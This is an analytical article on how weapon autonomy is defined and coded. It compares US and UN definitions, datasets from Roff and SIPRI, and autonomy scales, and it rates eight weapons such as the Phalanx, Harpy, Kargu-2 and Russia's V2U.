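The words "operating together" could give a rater more difficulty than the legal status. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. In the blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari illustrates the older wording with a military weather station. The station may send data to a missile battery, but it is not part of the weapon because the battery can fire without it.

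The chair said that the new phrase has the same meaning, but Sari is not convinced. In a network, a different sensor might find the target for each attack, and different software might check the result. All of these parts operate together in some sense, but the combination changes and may not be known in advance. A rater would then have to decide what the weapon is before deciding whether it is autonomous. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, thought an earlier draft was so narrow that it excluded AI software that only informs decisions about targets.

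### The two definitions as coding rules

A coding rule tells a rater which category to record for each case. Treated this way, the American and UN definitions agree about many weapons but disagree about some important ones:

| Case | Directive 3000.09 | UN characterisation |
|---|---|---|
| A person picks the target and the weapon flies itself there | Semi-autonomous | Outside, by implication |
| The weapon could pick targets, but its orders require a person's approval | Semi-autonomous if "can" means able and authorised, autonomous if it means only able | Inside |
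| The weapon attacks unless a person stops it | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if the person can act soon enough | Inside, if it can kill |
| A person picks a class of object and the weapon picks the object | Autonomous | Inside, if it can kill |
| The weapon picks its target but cannot kill | Autonomous | Outside |
| Landmine | Not covered | Depends on whether a trigger can "identify" and "select" |

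Weapons that can select targets but need approval to attack are likely to become common, because a software update can add target selection to drones already in service. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones that can attack only what an operator selects. An update lets them select their own targets, but the army's orders still require approval for each attack. The number of autonomous weapons then rises from zero to 1,000 under the UN rule but stays at zero under Just Security's reading of the American rule. If the army later authorises 50 of the drones to attack without approval, the American count rises to 50 and the UN count does not change. An analyst who used only one of these rules would miss either the update or the new orders.

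A definition based on capability also needs to limit which changes to a drone count, and the UN text's main sentence doesn't do this. Almost any armed drone with a camera and a computer could select targets if someone installed the right program. A rater might count only what the drone can do as delivered, or also what its crew could unlock in a minute, or what an engineer could add in a week. More drones count as autonomous when the rater allows more time for changes. An outsider would need access to the software to apply even the strictest version.

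Neither definition covers navigation. A missile that can navigate across a continent through heavy jamming gets the same code as one that needs a laser pointed at the target until impact, unless the second missile counts as manually guided, in which case the directive excludes it and it gets no code. For a measure of who controls an attack, this is mostly an advantage, because better navigation does not raise the rating. But the rating also would not change if a force's drones became able to fly without a data link, even though that link may have been the only way for a person to call off an attack.

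Both definitions also leave out how people make their choices. Horowitz and Kahn separate the use of a weapon from the targeting process before it, in which some militaries use AI to recommend targets. As with the Sheridan–Verplank levels, the code is the same whether an officer accepts a recommendation after two seconds or spends an hour checking it. The codes also do not record how many of the weapons a force owns or how often it uses them, so one prototype counts as much as a type of drone that a force launches every day.

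### A line or a degree

Horowitz and Kahn, who both advised on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, are mainly concerned with differences of degree. They argue that autonomy is a spectrum that depends on the technology and on how people choose to use it, though people want it to be a yes-or-no matter settled by some obvious technical feature. The same words can refer to a cruise missile that navigates without GPS or to a machine that decides by itself whom to kill. They think the confusion already affects policy, and mention the dozens of pages of detailed rules on autonomous weapons and AI in the Senate's draft defence bill.

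They also point out that the technology is old. In 1916 the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. promised that the mechanism of his light-following "electric dog" would guide torpedoes to their targets. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War could fly an aircraft towards its target. In Vietnam the United States used bombs that steered themselves onto bridges. By the 1980s, the Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns could detect and fire at threats faster than any person could.

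This history is weaker evidence for a spectrum than it seems, because it mixes navigation with target selection. The bombsight and the guided bombs automated navigation towards targets that people had chosen, while Patriot and the naval guns can also select targets. For target selection alone, there is a fairly clear break between a person choosing the specific object and a machine choosing it from a class.

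Differences of degree matter most among weapons that select their own targets. A munition that spends ten minutes searching one square kilometre for a single type of radar has far less choice of target than one that spends a day searching 1,000 square kilometres for any military vehicle, yet both definitions give them the same code. Horowitz and Kahn describe autonomy as the degree of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, which clearly differs between these two munitions.

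The argument for a yes-or-no definition is that a legal rule must either apply or not apply. An official needs to know whether a weapon requires senior review, and a commander needs to know whether an attack is lawful. Neither can decide from a description such as "fairly autonomous". Austria wants a protocol that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Commenting on the draft in August, the ICRC called paragraph 25 a workable definition and the foundation for all the provisions that follow it, including prohibitions on some uses.

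Any cutoff also gives designers a reason to barely meet it. A manufacturer could add an approval button that operators press without checking the target, and its drone would then count as semi-autonomous under the directive with hardly any more human control. The UN rule is harder to evade this way, because the drone could still attack without the button. But the rule also treats an army that examines every target carefully the same as one that lets its drones choose targets.

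The law can set a threshold for autonomy even though autonomy is a matter of degree, as it does for speed. The negotiators' text already combines a threshold with limits of degree. Paragraph 25 defines which weapons the rules cover, and the 2025 draft proposes limits on those weapons' time, area and number of engagements. A survey could likewise record who selects the target and then, for weapons that select their own, how long they may search, over what area and for what class of object.

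## Datasets that code weapons function by function

Under the American and UN definitions, a rater answers one main question about each weapon. A few researchers have instead checked hundreds of weapons against the same long list of functions, such as navigating, identifying an object or deciding to fire, and mostly recorded yes or no for each. The resulting table has a row for each weapon and a column for each function. Nobody has to judge how autonomous a weapon is as a whole unless someone adds up the columns to get an overall score.

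### Roff's survey of deployed weapons

By 2016 diplomats in Geneva had been discussing autonomous weapons for three years but usually mentioned only two or three weapons in service that seemed to qualify, such as the Harpy. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for more data on what states already had. Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, compiled a dataset from public sources. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) reports that the dataset covers 284 weapon systems, each coded on about 20 variables.

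*Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017), a set of slides from an earlier stage when the dataset had 256 systems, gives the sampling rule. Roff started with the five largest arms exporters (the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France), which had 73% of the market. She took the biggest manufacturers in each country from SIPRI's list of the world's top 100 arms companies, then coded the deployed systems they made.

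This rule is easy to state and repeat, but it selects weapons by manufacturer, which has little to do with autonomy. Israel was not among the five exporters, so a strict reading leaves out the Harpy, which diplomats mentioned repeatedly. SIPRI's list also omitted Chinese companies for lack of data, so Roff must have chosen them some other way.

The slides list 15 key variables. Fourteen are present or absent, and the other, fire control, runs from 0 to 4. Roff then combined most of the variables into three indices:

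| Index | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Self-mobility | Mobility, persistence, navigation, homing |
| Self-direction | Identifying targets, telling target images apart, ranking targets, acquiring targets, and an item labelled "weapon multi" |
| Self-determination | The decision to engage, automatic sharing of communications, setting goals and planning, changing its own goals, learning or adapting |

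Each index is a weighted sum, scaled so that the highest possible score is 1.0. Roff and Moyes intended the scores to show trends and relative differences between capabilities.

Roff found mainly that most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, while few if any had self-determination. She also saw a trend in newer systems, more towards better communications and target identification than towards new hardware. She expected militaries to give future weapons "more things and vaguer tasks", which would require more self-determination.

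The finding about self-determination depends partly on what Roff put in that index. If its five variables count equally, a munition that decides by itself to attack but can't plan, learn, share data or change its goals scores 0.2, while a drone that does all four of those things but waits for a person to approve each shot scores 0.8. A low score on self-determination therefore doesn't mean that a person decides whether to attack. Finding that out requires looking separately at the dataset's variable for the engagement decision.

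Homing raises a similar problem. Roff defined it as a weapon's ability to direct itself to follow an identified target, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*. The definition doesn't specify who or what identified the target. A missile that a pilot locked onto a particular aircraft before launch has homing, and presumably so does the Wren torpedo, which steered towards any ship it could detect by sound. Both count as having self-mobility, although the torpedo also did some of the target selection.

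OODA Loop relayed a report, apparently about Roff's survey, that the US military more commonly used AI to replace human operators than to help them. The codes alone can't support that conclusion, because they record that a machine can perform a function but not whether a person used to perform it, or still does when the automated function is switched off.

Roff studied human control in a separate part of the project. She considered the phrase "in the loop" unhelpful because people will always decide to use these weapons. She and Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, wrote a concept paper on "meaningful human control", which covered factors such as whether a person has accurate information and can intervene in time. None of these factors became one of the key variables.

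No version of the dataset later than the one with 284 systems appears to be public, so it describes the weapons of 2016.

### How the columns decide the ranking

Roff kept three separate indices, which avoids the worst effects of adding up functions. A single total is still tempting because it turns a large table into a ranking. The three weapons below are invented. The patrol drone flies very well, but its operator finds the target, chooses it and fires. The radar hunter is a simple loitering munition, and the sentry gun is bolted to a wall.

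| Function | Patrol drone | Radar hunter | Sentry gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes off by itself | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plans its route | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids obstacles | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flies without satellite signals | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lands by itself | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifies objects | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Selects the target | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Engages the target | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **4** | **3** |

The patrol drone ranks first because five of the eight functions concern flying, although it is the only one of the three weapons that leaves the whole attack to a person. If the coder merged those five functions into one called "navigates", the drone would drop to last with a total of 1, behind the radar hunter with 4 and the sentry gun with 3.

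Weighting the functions doesn't remove the problem, because the ranking then depends on the weights. If each of the last three functions counts 1.5 times as much as a flying function, the radar hunter scores 5.5, the patrol drone 5 and the sentry gun 4.5. If they count twice as much, the scores are 7, 5 and 6, and the sentry gun ranks above the drone. As with ALFUS, someone has to choose the weights, and facts about the weapons can't determine which weights are correct.

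The separate entries are still useful because they show that two of the three weapons select their own targets, and this count stays the same however many flying functions the coder adds.

### SIPRI's 381 systems

SIPRI used its dataset mainly for counts of this kind. Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, who compiled it for their 2017 report, rejected the idea that autonomy is a general attribute of a weapon. They thought the tasks a machine performs alone mattered more, since autonomous navigation may be harmless while autonomous targeting is not.

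As of April 2017, the dataset had 381 systems, deployed or under development, from 12 large arms-producing countries, including Israel. To qualify, a system needed an autonomous function in at least one of five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other machines or with troops) and health management. Unarmed robots qualified too, because someone might arm them later. Of the 381 systems, 175 were weapon systems, 195 were unarmed and 11 had an unclear status.

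The researchers used company websites, press releases, trade guides, newspapers, scientific articles, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find at least three independent sources for each system, which was often difficult, and used a colour code to grade the reliability of what they found.

| Area | All systems | Armed | Unarmed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 277 | 83 | 184 | 10 |
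| Targeting | 154 | 130 | 23 | 1 |
| Intelligence | 56 | 11 | 42 | 3 |
| Interoperability | 55 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Health management | 42 | 16 | 26 | 0 |

The numbers add up to more than 381 because a system can have functions in several areas. Boulanin and Verbruggen call mobility the predominant use of autonomy in military systems, which is true of the whole dataset. Among the armed systems, however, targeting is more common, at 74% against 47% for mobility. Unarmed drones and robots account for most of the mobility total.

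Targeting leads partly because the researchers excluded guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, which would have required a separate study. Nearly all such weapons steer themselves, so including them would have raised the figure for mobility. The dataset includes many air-defence systems but does not count the self-guided flight of the missiles they launch.

A larger limitation is that the dataset includes only systems with some autonomous function. It can therefore show what kinds of autonomy are common among those systems, but not what share of all weapons have any.

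The 154 systems with autonomous targeting differ greatly in what they leave to people:

- 49 can engage targets without an operator's direct involvement. Most of these protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles, generally under human supervision.
- 50 use target recognition as an aid, and a person decides whether to engage.
- 31 use it as an aid, but may or may not also be able to engage by themselves.
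- 24 are unarmed or of unclear status, and typically pass target information to others.

At least 49 of the 175 armed systems (28%) could therefore engage without direct human involvement. If all 31 uncertain systems could too, the figure would be 46%. That gap is wide, but readers can see how much is unknown, which a single score for each system would have hidden.

SIPRI intended to put the dataset on its website when the report came out. It has since published work on autonomous weapons and humanitarian law, but it does not seem to have updated the dataset. The counts are more than nine years old and predate the full-scale war in Ukraine. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that the use of machine learning to develop target-recognition software was still confined to experimental research.

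### What a one or a zero can mean

SIPRI could break down the 154 systems because its researchers recorded the human role as well as the function. If they had entered only a 1 for "targeting", a gun that fires by itself would have received the same code as a surveillance drone that marks ships on a screen.

Systems that get a 1 for navigation vary just as much. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, most systems described as navigating autonomously only follow a series of coordinates that a person entered. The MQ-4C Triton, an American surveillance drone, can plan its own route, although a person still sets its speed, altitude and objective. Both kinds of system get a 1, as does a ground robot that can drive itself only in places that were mapped beforehand and have not changed much since.

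Targeting performance also depends on conditions. In 2017, target-recognition software worked well in good weather against a plain background, but its rate of false detections rose sharply in worse weather or against a more cluttered background. It recognised tanks largely by their shape and height. A code of 1 for "identifies targets" could therefore be correct for a clear day in the desert but badly wrong for a village in the rain.

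The correct code for a weapon can depend on which sensor it is using. The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, has both a radar seeker and a camera. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a survey of ten systems for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, found that the maker advertised both operator control until the last moment and an optional "fully autonomous" mode. It was unclear what that mode involved. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) cites a possible explanation, which is that the munition can target by itself when it uses the radar seeker against something that is transmitting, but a person guides it when it uses the camera against something that isn't. On that account, the correct entry under "selects its own target" would be 1 for the radar seeker and 0 for the camera.

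Human approval is the hardest feature to code as a single digit. Kayser's entry for the Blowfish, a small Chinese armed helicopter drone, lists automatic engagement after an operator approves the attack. Coding engagement as 1 leaves out the approval, while coding it as 0 leaves out that the drone carries out the attack by itself once it has permission.

A zero is ambiguous in another way, since it can mean that the weapon lacks a function or that nobody has written about that function. Boulanin and Verbruggen suspected that their low count for health management reflected what brochures and newspapers mention. Few companies advertise that a drone can diagnose its own engine trouble. If more did, the count would rise even if the drones had been able to do so for years. The same could happen to the count for targeting, because, as Kayser notes, some companies use "autonomy" as a selling point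 while others prefer to stress human decisions.

### Catalogues that use words

Later surveys of weapons have mostly stopped using numbered autonomy levels. Kayser's ten entries follow a fixed template with fields such as range, payload and time of operation, but the autonomy field is free text. For the Seagull, an Israeli unmanned boat, Kayser lists navigation as autonomous and the rest as remote controlled, which is a good one-line profile. Kayser chose the ten for features that could inform the debate and did not argue that all of them were autonomous weapons, so they should not be treated as a sample.

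Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring* describes a similar rule for the campaign's continuing work. Its research team, Automated Decision Research, monitors existing and announced weapons with features that "might be informative" about autonomy, and has put examples in an online Weapons Monitor. This is a sensible way to find cases that deserve attention, but the number of entries will depend on how hard the team looks and what it finds informative. Stop Killer Robots also acknowledges that it is difficult to verify how much autonomy a system has over which functions.

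Watts and Bode's catalogue of 24 loitering munitions is more systematic. Three of the munitions are designed to attack radars, eight to attack armoured vehicles and 13 to attack people. Each entry describes autonomous attack, human control over targeting and autonomous flight under separate headings. These headings roughly match engagement, target selection and navigation, so the catalogue comes closer to a profile of each weapon than either of the big datasets does.

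Describing functions in words also let Watts and Bode record doubt. They wrote that Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, a munition that resembles the Harpy, could "possibly" operate without a person in the loop and "possibly" has some autopilot capability. Where they found nothing, they wrote "NDA", for "no data available", to distinguish missing information from a missing function. They warn that a munition may have latent features that no armed force has fielded, and that they don't know the rules of engagement under which crews operate it. The entries therefore mostly describe capability and provide little evidence about authorisation or use.

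The accompanying report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), found that makers advertise most of these munitions as needing a person to authorise each strike. It found references to AI for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2, and not for the original Harpy, which needs no such approval.

This detail makes it hard to count how many weapons share a feature. To find the number of munitions that select their own targets, a reader would have to go through all 24 entries and convert the text into codes. The catalogue is also still in its first version, with sources from January 2023 or earlier.

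Many weapon databases don't record autonomy. The Vertical Flight Society's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023) lists wingspan, weight, range, endurance and speed, but has no column for what the drone does without its operator. Manufacturers print the listed specifications on data sheets, and anyone can check a wingspan by measuring it.

### Recording capabilities instead of weapons

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly offered new frameworks rather than new counts. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, proposed a database that would list capabilities, such as facial recognition, instead of weapons. They argue that people can add autonomous capabilities to almost any weapon, so autonomous weapons don't form a class that anyone could usefully list or regulate.

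The proposed public, international database would have four fields: the capability, its intended uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. Developers would keep a longer record for each system, with 11 fields: the same four, the system's internal components, the external components it depends on, and questions for each of five stages of its life, from design to deployment.

Facial recognition can identify friendly soldiers as well as targets. Its risks include a loitering munition that picks out a particular person in a public place, or a weapon that attacks everyone with some characteristic, such as wearing glasses. The same software could therefore be fairly harmless in one weapon and alarming in another. A dataset that records only whether a weapon has facial recognition would not show this difference, which is a good reason to record intended use as well.

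The longer record would be far more informative than Roff's or SIPRI's, and would also cover how capabilities interact. Accurate navigation, for example, makes facial recognition more dangerous on a drone than on a fixed camera. But Conn and colleagues expect these records to stay mostly confidential, and the public database would not show which weapons have which capabilities. None of the 11 fields is specifically for whether a person must approve an attack. Developers would have to put that under risks, components or training, and might choose different fields or leave it out.

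*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) divides military AI by function, separating software that processes intelligence or recommends targets from software in the weapon itself. Within weapons, it distinguishes "last mile targeting", where a system has only limited autonomy or has lost contact with its operator, from control of a whole engagement and from control of a swarm. This helps in coding engagement, because a drone that finishes an attack its operator began before the link failed should get a different code from one that had no operator from the start, even though both dive on the target without an operator's control.

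### Where the codes need a ladder

Coding each function separately avoids the single grade that caused problems for most of the military scales, and it makes trends easier to interpret. If ten new drones can land themselves, the figure for landing rises while the figure for target selection stays the same.

Autonomy level scales are better at showing who controls a function than whether it is present. The British PACT scale, for example, distinguishes systems that act only with a person's approval from those that act unless a person stops them, which a yes-or-no column for engagement can't do. Both large datasets needed more detail than yes or no. Roff gave fire control five grades, and SIPRI sorted its targeting systems by whether a person decided on the engagement.

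A dataset could combine the two approaches by keeping a column for each function and recording whether a person is in, on or out of the loop instead of a digit. The patrol drone's operator would be in the loop for target selection and engagement. The radar hunter would have nobody in the loop for either. If the sentry gun had a switch between firing on approval and firing unless stopped, its engagement entry would be "in" for the first setting and "on" for the second, so the table would need a row for each setting.

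Such a table would still need a separate entry for "unknown", and for many weapons that would be the honest one.

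## Eight real weapons rated on each scale

Eight weapons already in use are a fair test of the scales because public sources describe all of them and disagree about some of them. They are the MQ-9 Reaper, the Switchblade 600, the Phalanx naval gun, the Patriot air-defence system, the Harpy, Anduril's Altius, the Kargu-2 and Russia's V2U. The Phalanx and Patriot date from the Cold War, and the V2U first appeared in combat in 2025.

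### Reaper and Switchblade 600

A pilot and a sensor operator control the Reaper, a large American drone, from a ground station that may be on another continent. The pilot can steer it by hand or let the autopilot follow a route, and if the link fails, the aircraft flies a route the crew set beforehand. People find and choose the target on video, and the crew decides whether to fire. If the weapon is a laser-guided missile, someone usually keeps a laser pointed at the target until impact. The Reaper's navigation can therefore be mostly automatic even though its target selection and engagement are manual.

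The Switchblade 600 is much smaller than the Reaper and destroys itself in the attack. Operators mostly flew earlier versions by hand until the final dive, but those versions kept pursuing a chosen target if they lost their link. A Reaper that loses its link cannot begin an attack, so jamming at the right moment would stop the Reaper but not the Switchblade. With both weapons, a person chooses the particular target and decides to attack it. These ratings apply only to the earlier Switchblades, since new software could add target selection without changing the airframe.

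### Phalanx and Patriot

The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radars, is a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. It is bolted to the deck, so it does no navigation. In automatic mode, the computer detects an object, determines whether it is a threat, aims and fires without a command from the crew. In manual mode, the computer recommends firing and a sailor must give the command.

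Patriot does the same job on land and at much longer range. Soldiers drive its radar, control station and launchers into position on trucks. Its software classifies objects as aircraft or missiles and ranks them by threat. The crew orders each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system launches unless the crew stops it. The interceptor missile steers itself for at least part of its flight, so Patriot would get a high level for navigation if the rater treats the missile as the weapon, and a low one if the rater treats the whole battery as the weapon.

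The sources hardly disagree about either system. ARI, an American policy group that wants Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in lethal attacks, lists both among weapons that can select and engage targets without a person triggering each shot. It adds that older systems such as Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why one fired. According to Boulanin, forces intend such defences to fire by themselves only when people would be too slow to respond.

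### Harpy

According to CEPA, the Harpy can stay over an area for up to nine hours looking for radar signals. A person chooses the area and the range of radio frequencies before launch, and the munition then operates without supervision. In 2017 Boulanin found that loitering weapons were the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets by themselves.

Nobody disputes that the Harpy picks the radar it attacks, but sources disagree about what to call it. Just Security considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, and dates the capability to the early 1990s. CEPA accepts that every stage of its operation is automated, but resists calling it fully autonomous because it cannot learn or change its rules, so its behaviour is predictable. The disagreement again comes from the difference between independence from people and sophistication.

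### Altius

Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which connect to its Lattice software. According to Just Security, the drones can fly themselves, recognise and track targets, and hunt in coordinated groups. Anduril describes teams of such systems under one human operator.

Anduril's marketing describes an operator on the loop, but its chief executive describes one in the loop. Both descriptions could be accurate for different settings or customers. But Anduril is the main source for both what the drone can do and how much restraint its users show, and outsiders have little independent evidence of either.

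### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition with rotors. It can hover, and it can fly either under an operator's control or by itself. The dispute over its use concerns the fighting around Tripoli in 2020, when the UN-recognised government was defending the city against forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar. A United Nations panel's report started the dispute, but CEPA points out that the panel offered no evidence that the Kargu-2 had used an autonomous mode.

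Even if everyone accepted the report that the Kargu-2 had no data link, that would not show that it selected its own targets. A Switchblade can also finish an attack without a link, against a target that a person chose. The panel would have needed to establish what the Kargu-2's operator did before the link was lost or switched off.

The evidence on the other side is not very good either. The manufacturer, STM, says the munition uses computer vision to identify and track targets but needs an operator to engage them. The CEPA article reports that an engineer who worked on the Kargu said in 2023 that it was not programmed to attack without human supervision. Both sources have an interest in the answer, and both describe the product in general, so the munitions in Libya three years earlier may have run different software. Their accounts also differ slightly. If an operator has to engage each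 target, the person is in the loop. "Supervision" could mean only that someone watches and can stop the attack, which would put the person on the loop.

### V2U

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the V2U's first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day by mid-May.

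The V2U has satellite and inertial guidance, and Ukrainian military intelligence thinks it can also compare its camera images with stored images of the ground. Operators could also fly versions from the first half of 2025 by video over the mobile phone network. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* similarly concludes that the drone can probably fly itself in a given direction, follow GPS or take a pilot's commands.

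Ukrainian intelligence says that the V2U can use AI to search for and select targets. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that V2Us Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, but those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of external communication. The study concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone.

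The best-known example of V2Us choosing their own targets predates that evidence. In May 2025, seven of the drones attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk, near a parcel office and a market. Beskrestnov said they apparently detected a cluster of vehicles and people, formed a circle and then dived. CSIS says they left a pre-planned mission to do so. But V2Us recovered weeks later still had modems, so an operator could have been involved in the May attack. The main evidence that the drones chose the targets themselves is how they flew.

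Observers can mistake human control for autonomy, or autonomy for human control, when they judge by a weapon's flight path. The same CSIS study discusses reports that another Russian munition, the Lancet, had attacked a fast boat under AI guidance. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage thought the manoeuvres looked more like a person's flying. Nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of the seven V2Us.

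Other writers imply that Russia reached this stage later, or has not quite reached it. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, suggests that a strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may be Russia's first use of a drone that could choose its target and detonate entirely on the decisions of onboard AI. If he is right, people had some part in the V2U's earlier attacks. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that drones with machine vision in general could not yet distinguish targets independently.

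CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the V2U "fully autonomous", but it also states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia has come closest. Both statements can be true if "end-to-end" is the stricter term. The paper describes an end-to-end system as one that receives only a goal, then plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike it. A V2U that followed a route people had planned, selected a vehicle by itself and always attacked in the same way would not meet that standard, even though nobody could intervene after launch.

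### The ratings

The ratings in the table are original to this comparison and come from applying each scale's wording to public descriptions of the weapons. No manufacturer, government or standards body has endorsed the ratings.

The Sheridan–Verplank columns use the 2000 wording. They rate navigation by who steers the weapon during its journey. They rate target selection and engagement by who decides, so a missile's last few seconds of self-guided flight do not raise its level. The ALFUS column uses the framework's descriptions of the operator's part, because the framework's time bands would put a drone near the top even if a person approved every attack. It treats the five weapons that destroy themselves as unmanned aircraft, not missiles.

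The NATO column uses the four levels that the alliance's industrial advisers proposed in 2004. Level 1 is remotely controlled, 2 is automated, 3 is autonomous without learning and 4 is autonomous with learning. The US column applies the Pentagon's 2023 directive to foreign weapons as if the United States owned them. The UN column applies the September 2026 characterisation, which depends on capability.

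| Weapon | Navigation | Target selection | Engagement | ALFUS human independence | NATO level | US category | UN characterisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | 1 by hand, 7 on autopilot | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | Semi-autonomous, or not covered | Outside |
| Switchblade 600 (earlier versions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, then 2 in the dive | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| Phalanx | None | 4 in manual, 6 in automatic | 5 in manual, 6 in automatic | Excluded | 2 or 3 | Operator-supervised autonomous | Inside |
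| Patriot | 1 | 4 in semi-automatic, 6 in automatic | 5 in semi-automatic, 6 in automatic | Excluded | 2 or 3 | Operator-supervised autonomous | Inside |
| Harpy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 or 3 | Autonomous | Inside |
| Altius | 7 | 4 in reported practice, 6 as marketed | 5 in reported practice, 6 as marketed | 4 in reported practice, 7 as marketed | 3 | Semi-autonomous in reported practice, operator-supervised as marketed | Inside |
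| Kargu-2 | 1 or 7 | 4 by the maker's account, 10 by the UN panel's | 5 by the maker's account, 10 by the UN panel's | 4 by the maker's account, 10 by the UN panel's | 2 or 3 | Semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on the account | Outside or inside, depending on the account |
| V2U | 1 if piloted, 10 without a modem | 1 if piloted, 10 without a modem | 1 if piloted, 10 without a modem | 0 if piloted, 10 without a modem | 1 if piloted, 3 without a modem | Autonomous | Inside |

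The Reaper may fall outside the directive when it carries laser-guided weapons, because the directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides manually. Autopilots are at level 7 because they correct the course without giving the pilot a chance to veto each correction, then show the result on a display.

ALFUS excludes missiles and artillery, which rules out Patriot and probably the Phalanx. The Phalanx is part of a crewed ship and is easier to classify as artillery than as an unmanned system, though a rater could argue for including it because nobody sits inside the gun and ALFUS accepts stationary machines. Of the eight weapons, ALFUS clearly covers only the Reaper.

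The V2U stays at NATO level 3 even though its software came from machine learning. Beskrestnov believed that Russia was using the drone's missions to train its AI, but that probably means engineers improve the software for later drones. No public source shows a V2U changing its own rules in service, and CEPA found no evidence that anyone had used self-learning weapons on the battlefield.

### The three hardest cells

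#### The Phalanx's engagement level in automatic mode

It is hard to tell whether the gun belongs at level 6, where the operator has a restricted time to veto, or level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the operator. The answer can depend on the missile's speed.

Suppose the radar picks up a missile 5 kilometres away and the gun opens fire when it is 2 kilometres away. The crew has 10 seconds to stop the gun if the missile flies at 300 metres a second, and 3.3 seconds if it flies at 900. Ten seconds is probably enough for an alert sailor who already suspects a mistake. It seems very unlikely that anyone could notice the object, doubt the computer and reach the control in 3.3 seconds.

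The table lists the Phalanx at level 6 because the 2000 wording sets no minimum time. With a minimum, a rater could choose between levels 6 and 7 by measuring the time available. ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. If level 6 had the same threshold, the Phalanx would rate level 6 against the slower missile and level 7 against the faster one. ARI's rule would not constrain the Phalanx itself, because ARI would exempt urgent defensive systems.

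#### The Harpy's target selection level

A person decides where the Harpy will search and which radar frequencies count as targets, so level 10 of the Sheridan–Verplank scale, where the computer decides everything, seems too high. None of the lower levels fits either. At levels 2 to 4 the computer narrows the choice for a person, but the scale has no level at which a person narrows the choice for the computer, as happens with the Harpy.

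Levels 5 and 6 require a person who can approve or veto the choice. Levels 7 to 9 require a machine that can report what it has done, at least in some circumstances. The Harpy has no such person and can't report, so level 10 is the closest match. Level 10 fits less well in the 1978 wording, where the computer also decides whether the job should be done, because the Harpy's crew has already decided that.

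Like the official definitions, level 10 does not show how much less choice of targets the Harpy has than a drone that may attack any vehicle in the same area.

#### The V2U's target selection level without a modem

The missing modem is very good evidence about engagement, because nobody can approve or cancel the drone's attack after launch if it cannot receive a signal. The missing modem is weaker evidence about target selection, because a person could have chosen the target before launch. For example, someone could load the coordinates or a picture of a building, and the drone could fly there and hit it without a link. That drone would be at level 1 for target selection, like a homing missile whose pilot picked the target aircraft.

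Three pieces of evidence favour level 10. Ukrainian intelligence says that the V2U selects targets. According to CSIS, it reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used program for detecting objects in images, and it carries a computer powerful enough to do so. Observers have also seen V2Us attack vehicles and people whose positions would have been hard to know before launch. None of this evidence is conclusive, and much of it comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Taken together, it makes it more likely than not that the later version selects targets independently.

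CSIS also says that the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion instead of sorting them into meaningful categories. YOLOv5 normally gives each object a category, so it is unclear how the Russian version works. This could affect the UN column, since the characterisation covers weapons that can "identify" a target as well as select and engage it. A drone that attacked whichever moving shape stood out most would arguably not identify anything. The table is based on the assumption that such a drone is still covered, because it would be strange to exclude a cruder and more dangerous weapon on those grounds.

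### The effect of operating modes

Switching a Phalanx from manual to automatic leaves most of its ratings in the table unchanged. The person moves from in the loop to on the loop, and the two Sheridan–Verplank levels for selecting and engaging targets rise to 6. The NATO level stays the same because the gun runs the same fixed program in both modes. ALFUS excludes the gun in both modes. The UN characterisation includes it in both, because the gun has the capability to fire by itself even when the crew has set it to manual.

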